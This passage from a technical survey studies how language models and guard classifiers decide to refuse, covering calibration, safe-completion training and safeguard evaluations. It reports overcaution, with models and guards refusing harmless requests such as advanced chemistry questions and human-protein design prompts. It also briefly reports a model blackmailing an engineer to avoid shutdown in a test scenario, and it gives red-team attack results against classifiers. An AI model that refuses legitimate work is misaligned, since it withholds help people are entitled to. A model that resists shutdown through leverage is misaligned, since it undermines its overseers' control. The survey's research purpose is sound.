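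Corrections spread less widely than refusals in these experiments. After 12 rounds of training, adding harmless requests from the political pairs cut wrong refusals on new pairs from 53.0% to 4.6%, but refusals of safe XSTest prompts stayed at 13.2%. The pattern was the same in a second model. To reduce those refusals, López-Ávila and colleagues needed different contrast data: harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words. In the experiment with dated questions, the contrast data may have protected trivia questions because both are plain factual questions.

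A threshold cannot fix this kind of spread. If a model gives mathematics problems the same score as harmful requests, any threshold that lets the problems through also lets the harmful requests through. Separate thresholds for each category help only if the model can classify requests by category.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite failure, in which good behaviour does not spread far enough. This Anthropic paper covers misconduct by the model itself, such as blackmailing an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. That problem differs from answering harmful requests, but the same question about narrow training examples applies.

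Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios like those in the test, keeping only responses in which the model behaved well. The misconduct rate fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses to the same kind of scenarios, using extra instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. The actions were again correct, but the responses now also gave reasons, and the misconduct rate fell to about 3%.

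In another dataset, which contained no scenarios of that kind, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data reduced the misconduct rate to about 1%, matching the result from roughly 85 million tokens of scenarios close to the test. The advice data also improved behaviour more than those scenarios did on a broader automated assessment. Most of the effect depended on the quality of the answers. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution.

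The two kinds of failure are compatible. Refusals are short and uniform, and a model can learn to give them in response to any feature of the training requests, including harmless features. To act well in an unfamiliar situation, a model needs to know which feature matters. An example of the right action doesn't show this by itself, but reasons help narrow it down. The results on explanations in *Refuse without Refusal* fit this account, since the model trained on reasons refused far fewer harmless prompts. However, neither study tested the account directly, and longer, better-written responses could help in other ways.

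### Safe partial answers as a third action

The threshold theorem gives a rule for choosing the lowest-cost action from a fixed list with given costs. Training can teach a model an action that isn't on the list, such as giving a safe partial answer.

In the earlier example with three actions, a harmful answer costs 20 and a needless refusal costs 1. For a request with a 4.8% chance of harm, answering and refusing both have an expected cost of 0.95, while a partial answer has an expected cost of 0.38. If a model can only comply or refuse, no threshold can bring the expected cost of this request below 0.95. If more training lowered the cost of a partial answer to a harmful request from 4 to 2, the partial answer's expected cost would fall to 0.29.

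OpenAI's safe-completion training is the best-documented attempt to do this. Yuan and colleagues first train the model on examples of three types of response: a full answer, a partial answer within safety limits, and a refusal with a reason and some alternatives. They then use the product of the helpfulness and safety grades described earlier in reinforcement learning. OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on illicit behaviour from whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing to whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. The new policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work but no instructions.

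Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training, and kept everything else the same. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. The safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe responses to prompts with unclear intent and was about as safe as the refusal-trained version on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Its safe responses were also more helpful, by a small margin for benign and unclear prompts and by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious ones.

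Part of that largest gain comes from the scoring scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with safety information 2. A model can therefore gain a point without helping the user do what they asked. The gains on benign and unclear prompts are better evidence that the model had learned a useful third action.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's responses as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion response more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained response 30% of the time. The share of clearly unsafe responses was a third lower for the safe-completion version.

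Partial answers also change the cost of a false negative. On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the safe-completion version made slightly more errors than the refusal-trained version, but its unsafe responses tended to be less harmful, so its total cost might still be lower. If the average harm of a wrong answer fell from 20 to 10, the threshold for refusing instead of answering would rise from 4.8% to 9.1%. The best threshold therefore depends on how the model was trained to answer, and an operator who changes the model should recalculate it.

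On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the controlled pair were equally safe, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues also compared two released models, GPT-5 and the older, refusal-trained o3. Among unsafe responses to these prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The models differ in many other ways, so safety training may explain only part of that gap.

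A separate model can also supply the third action. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write responses and another to review them. When the reviewer flags a response as unsafe or needlessly unhelpful, it gives written advice and the first model tries again. A response gets a reward of 1 if it has neither fault and 0 otherwise, so the two errors are penalized equally. Unsafe responses fell from 39.0% with the original model to 4.6% on a test of attacks, and needless refusals fell from 45.3% to 9.9% on a test of harmless prompts.

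Better classification alone was not enough to produce this result. Zhang and colleagues gave the first model the correct verdict on each response in a fixed sentence, without any specific advice. This worked less well than the trained reviewer's feedback. The advice was especially important for getting the model to replace a refusal with a useful answer.

The third action may not always need further training. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes an earlier method, SafeSteer, that pushes a model's internal activations towards safe content during generation. *ALTSTEER* itself aims to turn refusals into explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses.

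## Measurements of calibration in tuned models and guard models

The threshold formula gives the lowest-cost decisions only if the probabilities are accurate near the threshold. At a cost ratio of 99, a score of 1% has to mean about a 1% chance of harm. Researchers have measured the calibration of many language models and guard models, but usually with a statistic that is a poor measure of calibration near thresholds this low.

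### Expected calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error, researchers sort cases into bins by score. For each bin they take the gap between the average score and the share of cases that turned out positive. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{average score}_b - \text{share positive}_b\,\bigr|$$

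Here is an invented guard model with 1,000 requests in three bins.

| Requests | Average score | Harmful requests | Gap | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.5% | 16 (2%) | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| 120 | 30% | 42 (35%) | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| 80 | 90% | 68 (85%) | 0.05 | 0.004 |

The total is 0.022, which is better than that of any real guard model in the studies below. But with a threshold of 1%, the guard lets through all 800 requests in the first bin, and the 16 harmful ones cost 16 × 99 = 1,584, whereas blocking the whole bin would have cost 784.

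Suppose another guard scores the first bin correctly and is wrong by 30 percentage points in each of the other two. Its calibration error is 0.06, nearly three times as large, but it makes no wrong decisions at this threshold because both of those bins are far above 1%.

Most studies make the problem worse by measuring confidence in the chosen label. A 0.5% chance of harm then counts as 99.5% confidence in "safe". With the usual ten bins, every request with a chance of harm below 10% or above 90% goes into the top bin. Errors on either side of a 1% threshold can cancel out inside that bin.

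### What tuning does to a model's probabilities

Base models, which have only been pretrained, are often fairly well calibrated on factual questions. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their tuned versions on about 22,000 trivia questions. It measured a model's confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens, and defined a confident error as a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 95%.

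| Model | Accuracy, base and tuned | Calibration error, base and tuned | Confident errors, base and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52%, 42% | 0.097, 0.378 | 97, 1,366 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46%, 38% | 0.042, 0.400 | 50, 1,768 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55%, 46% | 0.018, 0.262 | 38, 596 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 58%, 48% | 0.017, 0.264 | 56, 560 |
| Qwen3 14B | 51%, 43% | 0.066, 0.371 | 104, 2,061 |

Some of this increase comes from the chat format in which tuned models normally receive questions. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues gave three tuned models the same plain prompts as the base models. Confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral 7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3 8B and from 637 to 108 for Llama 3 8B, compared with 63, 92 and 18 for the base models. They attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights, but by these counts the format accounts for about half of it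 in Mistral, two thirds in Qwen and 85% in Llama. Even with plain prompts, the tuned models made about four to fourteen times as many confident errors as their base models.

One proposed cause is "preference collapse", in which training on human preferences pushes probability towards the favoured answer and away from alternatives that may also be correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes this in its review of earlier work. The conversation itself may also contribute, since tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

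Huang and colleagues tried limiting how far preference training can push the preferred and rejected answers apart. In Mistral 7B, this removed up to 850 confident errors, or 35% of those made after ordinary preference training. About 1,550 remained, compared with fewer than 100 for the base model.

### Training that rewards accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning often gives a reward of 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. A model that chooses "unsafe" with 60% confidence receives the same reward as one that chooses it with 99.9%, so this reward doesn't train the model to report the right probability.

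In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on content moderation. They trained Qwen3 models on 500 prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset and tested them on the rest and on a separate dataset, XSTest. The table gives the results for the 8B model.

| Training | Accuracy, OpenAI data | Calibration error, OpenAI data | Accuracy, XSTest | Calibration error, XSTest |
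|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 0.173 | 83.6% | 0.155 |
| Supervised, on the correct label | 88.1% | 0.039 | 86.8% | 0.068 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for correctness | 88.8% | 0.107 | 86.2% | 0.135 |
| The same with a confidence term | 88.5% | 0.071 | 88.7% | 0.064 |

Supervised training used the ordinary logarithmic loss on the word "safe" or "unsafe", the theoretically recommended choice. It gave the lowest calibration error on both datasets for the two smaller models and on the OpenAI data for this larger one.

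The models trained by reinforcement learning reason in writing before they decide, which makes the probability of the final decision unreliable. Before this training, between 95% and nearly 100% of sampled responses gave the final decision a probability above 99%. When Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to the opposite label, the decision flipped in at least 92% of cases, still with near certainty. The final decision mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability measures how clearly the reasoning pointed to a label. A guard model that reasons before its verdict could have the same problem.

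The proposed remedy adds a loss on the decision word alone. The target is full confidence when the decision is correct and an even split between the labels when it is wrong. This reduces overconfidence but cannot remove it, even in principle. If two-way decisions are right 80% of the time, the average target confidence is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%, which is still 10 percentage points above the accuracy.

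The Brier score does not have this flaw. It penalizes a stated probability $q$ by its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

which is lowest at $q = p$. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) used the Brier score as a reward for AI judges that predict how people's preferences divide between two responses. On Gemma 2 9B, the judge trained this way had both the best Brier score and the highest agreement with people of all the methods compared. Better calibration did not require giving up accuracy. The same reward could train a model to estimate the chance that a request is harmful, but refusal tuning normally rewards the response and asks for no estimate.

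### Confidence that models state in words

Many commercial models do not reveal their token probabilities, so researchers ask them to state how confident they are. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) did this in *RefusalBench* for questions whose source text is inadequate. They started with 100 questions that all the leading models they tested could answer from a passage, then added defects to the passages, such as two conflicting revenue figures or a missing name. A model should still answer if the defect is mild, but refuse and name the problem if it is serious.

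Calibration error was between 0.226 and 0.519 on refusals and between 0.406 and 0.580 on answers. The models stated maximum confidence in more than 73% of their responses, while their accuracy was between 40% and 69%. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made but refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered. An operator could use a threshold to make it less cautious only if its confidence scores differed between these two groups of questions, and most of the scores are the same.

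More recent models do better on other questions. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, the worst being Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

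The paper treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but the score also improves when a model knows more of the answers. The random guesser is perfectly calibrated and still scores 0.1875. The leading scores therefore show a good combination of knowledge and self-assessment, but not that answers given with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time, and 200 questions are too few to check this.

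### Stating the penalty in the prompt

If a model had good probabilities, an operator could simply tell it the costs. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose this for factual questions. They argue that most benchmarks give the same zero for "I don't know" as for a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses outscores one that admits uncertainty. They would have benchmarks state a threshold $t$ in the instructions, with 1 point for a correct answer, none for abstaining and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a mistake. Answering has a positive expected score when

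$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t$$

where $p$ is the chance that the answer is correct. At a threshold of 0.75 a mistake costs 3 points, and at 0.9 it costs 9. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on another scale. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85.

This adjustment is made in the prompt at decision time. The same could be done for harmful requests by telling a chatbot that a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal.

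Small models barely respond to the value of a stated threshold for answering. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. With a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

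Moon also tested whether the models merely lacked a good estimate of their own accuracy. The prompt gave the model a threshold and the probability that its answer was correct, then asked it to give the answer or abstain. Even with this information, the models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

Larger models respond more to the threshold, but not reliably. Moon reports that four leading models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that never answers. Kumaran and colleagues, whom Moon also cites, found that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 0.1.

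A tuned model's token probabilities may still contain the information needed for a better decision. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) recalibrated GPT-4o's token probabilities and found that they closely tracked its error rate. They were also the best predictor of when the model abstained if it was given no threshold. An operator could apply a threshold to such a score outside the model.

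Moon tested an external threshold by asking each model, in a fresh chat, whether its answer was correct, then recalibrating the probability of "yes" and comparing it with the threshold. With this method, raising the threshold could not increase the number of answers. When the calibration data came from the test questions, the external threshold clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at 0.5, but its advantage at 0.75 was uncertain. When it was calibrated on one trivia dataset and used on another, it did worse than the instruction at 0.75.

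On this evidence, a tuned model deciding alone does not meet the theorem's condition. This is true even with the refusal marker of Jain and colleagues, which gives the operator a number to threshold. That number estimates how often the training data pair similar requests with refusals, not the chance of harm in real traffic.

### Calibration of guard models

Guard models should be closer to calibrated, since they train on labels and report a score. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on public datasets. Average calibration error ranged from 0.144 to 0.285 for guards judging users' requests and from 0.114 to 0.280 for those judging models' answers. Several of the guards made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence.

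Calibration error varied widely between datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average error on requests, but its error on individual datasets ranged from 0.044 to 0.338. On requests that used jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safety training), it classified well, with an F1 score of 0.928, but its calibration error was 0.349.

A guard's calibration also depends on which model wrote the answers it classifies. Liu and colleagues grouped answers to jailbreaks by the model that wrote them. Llama Guard 2 had a calibration error of 0.058 on answers from Qwen and 0.394 on answers from Zephyr. They suggest that training on answers from many models helps a guard generalize. That may be true of its classifications, but WildGuard was trained this way and its calibration error still ranged from 0.092 to 0.373. Some of this spread may be noise, because the groups were small. An operator who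 replaces the chatbot that a guard monitors should still recalibrate the guard, even if the guard itself is unchanged.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guards with six general-purpose chat models instructed to flag unsafe content. All were tested on the same items, half of which were harmful. On datasets that did not overlap with the guards' training data, the guards had an average calibration error of 0.13, against 0.205 for the chat models. All four guards also raised fewer false alarms than the average chat model, but two missed far more harmful items. ShieldGemma missed half the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

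Among the chat models, OLMo 2 had nearly the lowest calibration error, at 0.127, but missed 54% of the harmful items. Replacing the answer letters with "flag" and "do not flag" changed its false-alarm rate on one dataset from 3% to 73%. A score that depends this heavily on the prompt needs recalibrating whenever the prompt changes.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of guard, LLaDA-Guard. It hides parts of a text and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming that the text is safe and then that it is unsafe. The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities. LLaDA-Guard was better calibrated than Qwen3Guard, with an average calibration error of 0.0875 against 0.1384, and it made fewer mistakes with over 90% confidence.

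Qwen3Guard ranked the texts slightly better, though, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.941 against 0.927. Recalibration can improve the probabilities without changing the ranking, so a recalibrated Qwen3Guard might make better decisions than the other model, but Lek and colleagues did not test this.

### Repairing a guard's scores

Temperature scaling divides a guard's raw values by a constant $T$ before converting them into probabilities. This divides the log-odds by $T$, so a $T$ above 1 moves every score towards 50%. With $T = 2$, a score of 1% becomes 9%. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest logarithmic loss on labelled data.

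Contextual calibration needs no labeled examples. The developer gives the guard model an input without content, such as a single space, and treats the probabilities it outputs as a measure of its bias. For each real input, the developer divides each label's probability by the probability that label received for the input without content, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Liu and colleagues tried both. They fitted the temperature on XSTest and used it on all the other datasets. The table gives average calibration errors.

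| Guard | Requests, as released | Requests, temperature | Requests, contextual | Answers, as released | Answers, temperature | Answers, contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.263 | 0.258 | 0.227 | 0.194 | 0.191 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.232 | 0.205 | 0.302 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.306 |
| Aegis Guard (Permissive) | 0.220 | 0.217 | 0.218 | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.200 |
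| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.188 | 0.183 | 0.208 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.333 |

The paper calls contextual calibration impressively effective for requests, but the largest improvement in the table's requests columns is 0.029. It was harmful for WildGuard because WildGuard gives a blank input a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 199. A request with an "unsafe" score of 1% ends up at 67%. WildGuard's calibration error fell almost to zero on a set of harmful requests but rose from 0.338 to 0.587 on OpenAI's moderation data.

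Temperature scaling reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 in Hu's chat models, a far better result than in Liu and colleagues' tests. The main reason is probably that Hu fitted each temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, while Liu and colleagues tested theirs on different datasets from those used for fitting. Moon's external threshold also lost its advantage when the calibration data came from a different source. An operator should therefore recalibrate on labelled examples of their own traffic.

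Real traffic also contains much less harm than these test sets. Suppose a guard is calibrated on Hu's test items, half of which are harmful, and 1% of real requests are harmful. The base-rate correction then converts the 1% threshold for a cost ratio of 99 to a score of 50% on the test items. Temperature scaling never moves a score across 50%, so it would change no decisions. At a cost ratio of 20, the threshold corresponds to a score of 83%. With a temperature of 6, which is typical of those Hu fitted, a request needs a raw score of about 99.993% to reach that threshold. An operator who applied the 83% threshold to raw scores would block many requests that should go through. These conversions are rough, because test sets built from difficult cases are unlikely to resemble real traffic.

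Checking calibration directly near a 1% threshold takes many labels. To confirm that 1% of requests scored around 1% are harmful, to within half a percentage point, an operator needs about 1,500 labelled requests from that score range, which is more than the roughly 1,400 items in Hu's whole benchmark. None of these studies shows that a guard meets the theorem's condition at such a threshold, and most show that guards fail to meet it on average. Recalibration can correct this with enough labels from the right traffic, but it does not remove the grouping loss.

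### Thresholds with a guaranteed false-positive rate

An operator who doubts the probabilities can set a limit on false positives instead. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, do this with conformal prediction, which needs only a fixed scoring system and a set of cases known to be harmless. For a new case with score $s$, they count how many of the $n$ harmless cases score at least as high and compute

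$$\text{p-value} = \frac{1 + \text{number of harmless cases scoring } s \text{ or more}}{n+1}$$

The system acts when this value is at most $\alpha$, the highest false-positive rate the operator will accept. With 2,000 harmless cases and a limit of 1%, it acts on a new case if no more than 19 of those cases score at least as high.

The guarantee holds because a new harmless case from the same source as the other 2,000 is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top 20 is therefore 20/2,001, just under 1%. Ties can only lower the false-positive rate. The scores do not have to be calibrated. The false-positive guarantee holds even if they are useless, though the system would then catch almost no harmful cases.

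Bista and colleagues tested the method on public collections of email, where a positive is phishing or spam. The limit was 1%.

| Scoring model | Threshold from validation data: caught | False positives | Conformal threshold: caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 0.1% |

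Claude gave only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10, so each change of threshold reclassified a large block of emails. No GPT-4o threshold put false positives just below the 1% limit, and the loosest one that met the limit missed nearly half the unwanted mail. Averaging three randomized runs gave GPT-4o 105 different scores, and it then caught 73.2% of the unwanted mail with 0.5% false positives.

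Claude overshot fourfold with the ordinary threshold, which is too much to be chance, since the validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails. The ordinary method may have handled tied scores badly, or the validation emails may have differed from the test emails. If ties were the cause, a simple rule that counted ties properly would have done about as well as the conformal method.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the known harmless cases and the new ones could swap places without changing the probabilities. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate email from one collection and tested it on another, the false-positive rate was 2.1%, twice the limit. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only 100 harmless emails per set, the false-positive rate averaged 0.6% and varied by about that much from one set to the next, so they recommend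 using at least 1,000. Any change to the scoring model requires a new calibration.

For a chatbot, the harmless requests would have to come from current traffic, and people would have to confirm that they are harmless. A new group of customers or a change in what people ask could break the guarantee. Attackers who reword harmful requests would not break the guarantee, which covers only harmless requests, but they could reduce the share of harmful requests that the guard catches.

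The limit on false positives also does not depend on the cost ratio, so the threshold may be far from the one with the lowest cost. If false negatives cost more, an operator could apply the same method to known harmful requests to limit the share that the guard misses. That guarantee would be harder to keep because attackers change their requests to look unlike those the operator has collected.

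## Measurements of refusal and blocking in deployed systems

Companies that run chatbots usually combine trained refusals with guard models. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on such a combination, and outside researchers have measured how often deployed models refuse questions about biology. A company can count how much ordinary traffic its system refuses, but it has to use staged attacks to estimate how much harm the system misses, because harmful requests that pass unnoticed aren't recorded as errors.

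### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained two guard classifiers from a written list of permitted and restricted topics. They call this list a constitution, though it is separate from the one Anthropic uses to train Claude. A language model turned the list into example requests and answers, and the researchers fine-tuned other language models on the examples. One classifier checks the request, and the other scores the answer at every token and stops it when the score passes a threshold.

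The prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic because its developers had prioritized catching attacks. An improved version with the same rules refused about 1.74%. It also let through fewer attacks in a sample of prompts that hired testers wrote, so the lower refusal rate did not come only from a change of threshold. However, the testers had aimed those prompts at the prototype, so the comparison may favor the later version.

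Another version of the guard covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 random conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Given sampling error alone, the true increase could be between about 0.2 and 0.6 points. On a separate set of attacks, the guard raised the share blocked from 14% to 95%.

If one request in 100,000 is an attack like those in the test, these figures imply that the guard would stop 81 more attacks and refuse about 38,000 more requests out of 10 million. It would break even if one harmful answer were as bad as about 470 needless refusals. Most people would probably put that ratio much higher for help with chemical weapons.

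Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds by trying combinations for the two classifiers rather than starting from a cost ratio. They kept the combination that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

The guard added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Requests averaged about 19,300 tokens, including any documents and earlier messages, and answers about 600. Both classifiers cost the same per token, so about 97% of the guard's cost came from reading requests.

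### A cheap first stage

The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), skips the separate classifier for most exchanges. It first scores each exchange with a probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already computes, which takes almost no extra compute. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the request and answer together. The system then combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

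Anthropic tested this system in December 2025 as a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which normally means scoring real requests in the background. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. More than 99 of every 100 exchanges that the probe found suspicious therefore went through. A false positive in the probe costs only some computing, so its threshold can be low. (The two-stage spam filter described earlier also reserved its specialist for suspicious cases.)

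The table compares four guards from the paper. A serious failure is an attack that got harmful answers to more than five test questions.

| Guard | Computing cost (earlier guard = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious failures | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier guard, separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
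| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

If the earlier guard added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the new one adds less than 1%.

The evidence on errors is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but they measured 0.073% for their own version of the earlier guard. Most of the apparent improvement must therefore come from other differences, such as the rules, thresholds and traffic. There were also few serious failures. At the earlier guard's failure rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 failures on average, and one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

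The probe's training treats the two errors unequally. Each training label describes a whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless text even if only one later turns harmful. If equal numbers turn harmful and stay harmless, the ordinary logarithmic loss would train the probe to output 50% throughout the shared opening.

Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token in proportion to $e^{z}$, where $z$ is the probe's current raw score. A token with $z = 2$ (an 88% chance of harm) counts about 55 times as much as one with $z = -2$ (12%). A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation therefore adds far more to the loss than a low score given before any harm has appeared.

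A smaller share of attacks succeeded against probes trained with this weighting than against probes trained without it, with every threshold set so that the probe refused 0.1% of WildChat. Averaging the scores over 16 tokens also reduced the share, and using both worked best. Because the refusal rates were equal, a different threshold cannot explain the gain. However, the weights correct a mismatch between the labels and the decisions and do not represent a cost ratio.

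### Guards on unfamiliar subjects

A guard that almost never interrupts ordinary conversations can still interrupt specialists often. Sharma and colleagues ran the chemical-weapons guard, which raises the overall refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, on harmless chemistry questions. It blocked 1.50% of the questions from MMLU, which cover school and college material, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, which are at graduate level. A working chemist might therefore have about one in four harmless advanced questions blocked.

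Raising the threshold would help the chemist but let more attacks through. A larger classifier can reduce one error without increasing the other. When Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers that caught the same share of attacks, the larger ones generally blocked fewer harmless questions from both tests. They conclude that the false positives mainly reflect the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry. In the earlier comparison of safety-trained models, the larger model also refused fewer harmless requests.

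Adding training examples from the list of permitted topics also improved the guard's attack detection by more than 40%, with thresholds calibrated on harmless requests. These examples serve the same purpose as contrast data in a tuned model.

Guard classifiers built from the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku outperformed those built from a version that Anthropic had already trained to be harmless. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the harmless version had learned a broader idea of harm, for example that any discussion of explosives is dangerous, and that this conflicted with the classifiers' narrower rules.

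Protein sequences are a more extreme test, because few people can tell by looking at one whether it is a toxin. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) asked three Claude models to screen 482 safe stand-ins for toxins and 362 harmless proteins. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 82.8% of the stand-ins and 37.6% of the harmless proteins. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to assess 76.3% of the stand-ins and 6.6% of the harmless proteins. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none and allowed every stand-in.

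In the next table, a sequence counts as blocked if the model declined to assess it or judged it hazardous. The last row is for a separate classifier that Ali and colleagues trained on labelled sequences, with its threshold set to match Opus's false-positive rate.

| System | Toxins blocked | Harmless proteins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.2% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.0% | 8.0% |
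| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Specialist classifier | 98.8% | 8.0% |

Sonnet blocked one more toxin than Opus, but also 107 more harmless proteins. It would be the better screen only if missing one toxin were worse than blocking 107 harmless proteins, assuming toxins and harmless proteins occur in the same proportion as in the test.

The specialist's advantage shows the value of training on the right subject. It is weaker evidence about guards and refusals in general, because the Claude models had no such training and declining a request is not really a judgement about the sequence. In an earlier measurement, the provider's usage-policy filter blocked the requests to Opus, so some declines may not have come from the model. The specialist's performance at strict settings is also uncertain. At a false-positive rate of about 1.1%, it caught 72% of the toxins, but the 95% interval is wide,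 from 43% to 89%, because only four harmless proteins determined the threshold.

### An audit of biology refusals

Anyone who wants to change a refusal needs to know which part of the system produced it. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *RefusalBench*, an audit of 19 models that shares its name with the earlier benchmark of questions about defective passages. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The three prompts in a set describe the same task but have different targets. One targets a human protein, one a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen. Another 15 prompts ask for help that any safe model should refuse. Each model received every prompt five times.

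The table gives the share refused by seven of the models.

| Model | Human protein | Dangerous pathogen | Toxin or controlled pathogen | Plainly harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
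| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

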